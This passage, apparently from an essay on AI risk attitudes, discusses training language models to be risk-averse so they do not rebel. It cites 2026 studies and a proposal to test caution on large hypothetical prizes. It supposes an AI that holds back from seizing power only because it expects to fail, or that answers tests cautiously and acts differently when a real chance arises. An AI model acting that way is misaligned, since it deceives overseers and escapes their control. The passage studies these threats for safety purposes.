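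A cautious choice may also have little to do with diminishing returns. An AI might decline to rebel because it expects to fail, and would change its mind as its abilities grew. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) addresses this by separating a model's estimate of risk from how it acts on that estimate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models the St Petersburg game, varying features such as the cut-off point, the number of rounds and the player's wealth. They warn that a model can give cautious answers without reasoning about risk as people do.

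Developers can teach caution quickly, at least in small gambles. Thornley and MacAskill cite an experiment in which 32 training examples were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-4o choose cautiously. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues used several methods to train a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to be cautious in low-stakes gambles, then asked it about astronomical ones. The caution carried over substantially but imperfectly.

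Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs on prizes below $1,000 and testing them on prizes of up to $100,000. Such a test could confirm that an AI was as cautious as their main example, but it would barely distinguish the $3.93 million AI from a linear one. The $3.93 million AI would value a 50% chance of $100,000 at about $48,750, while a linear AI would value it at $50,000. An AI that answered every hypothetical question cautiously might still act differently when it had a real chance to seize power, and nobody can safely train it on that choice.
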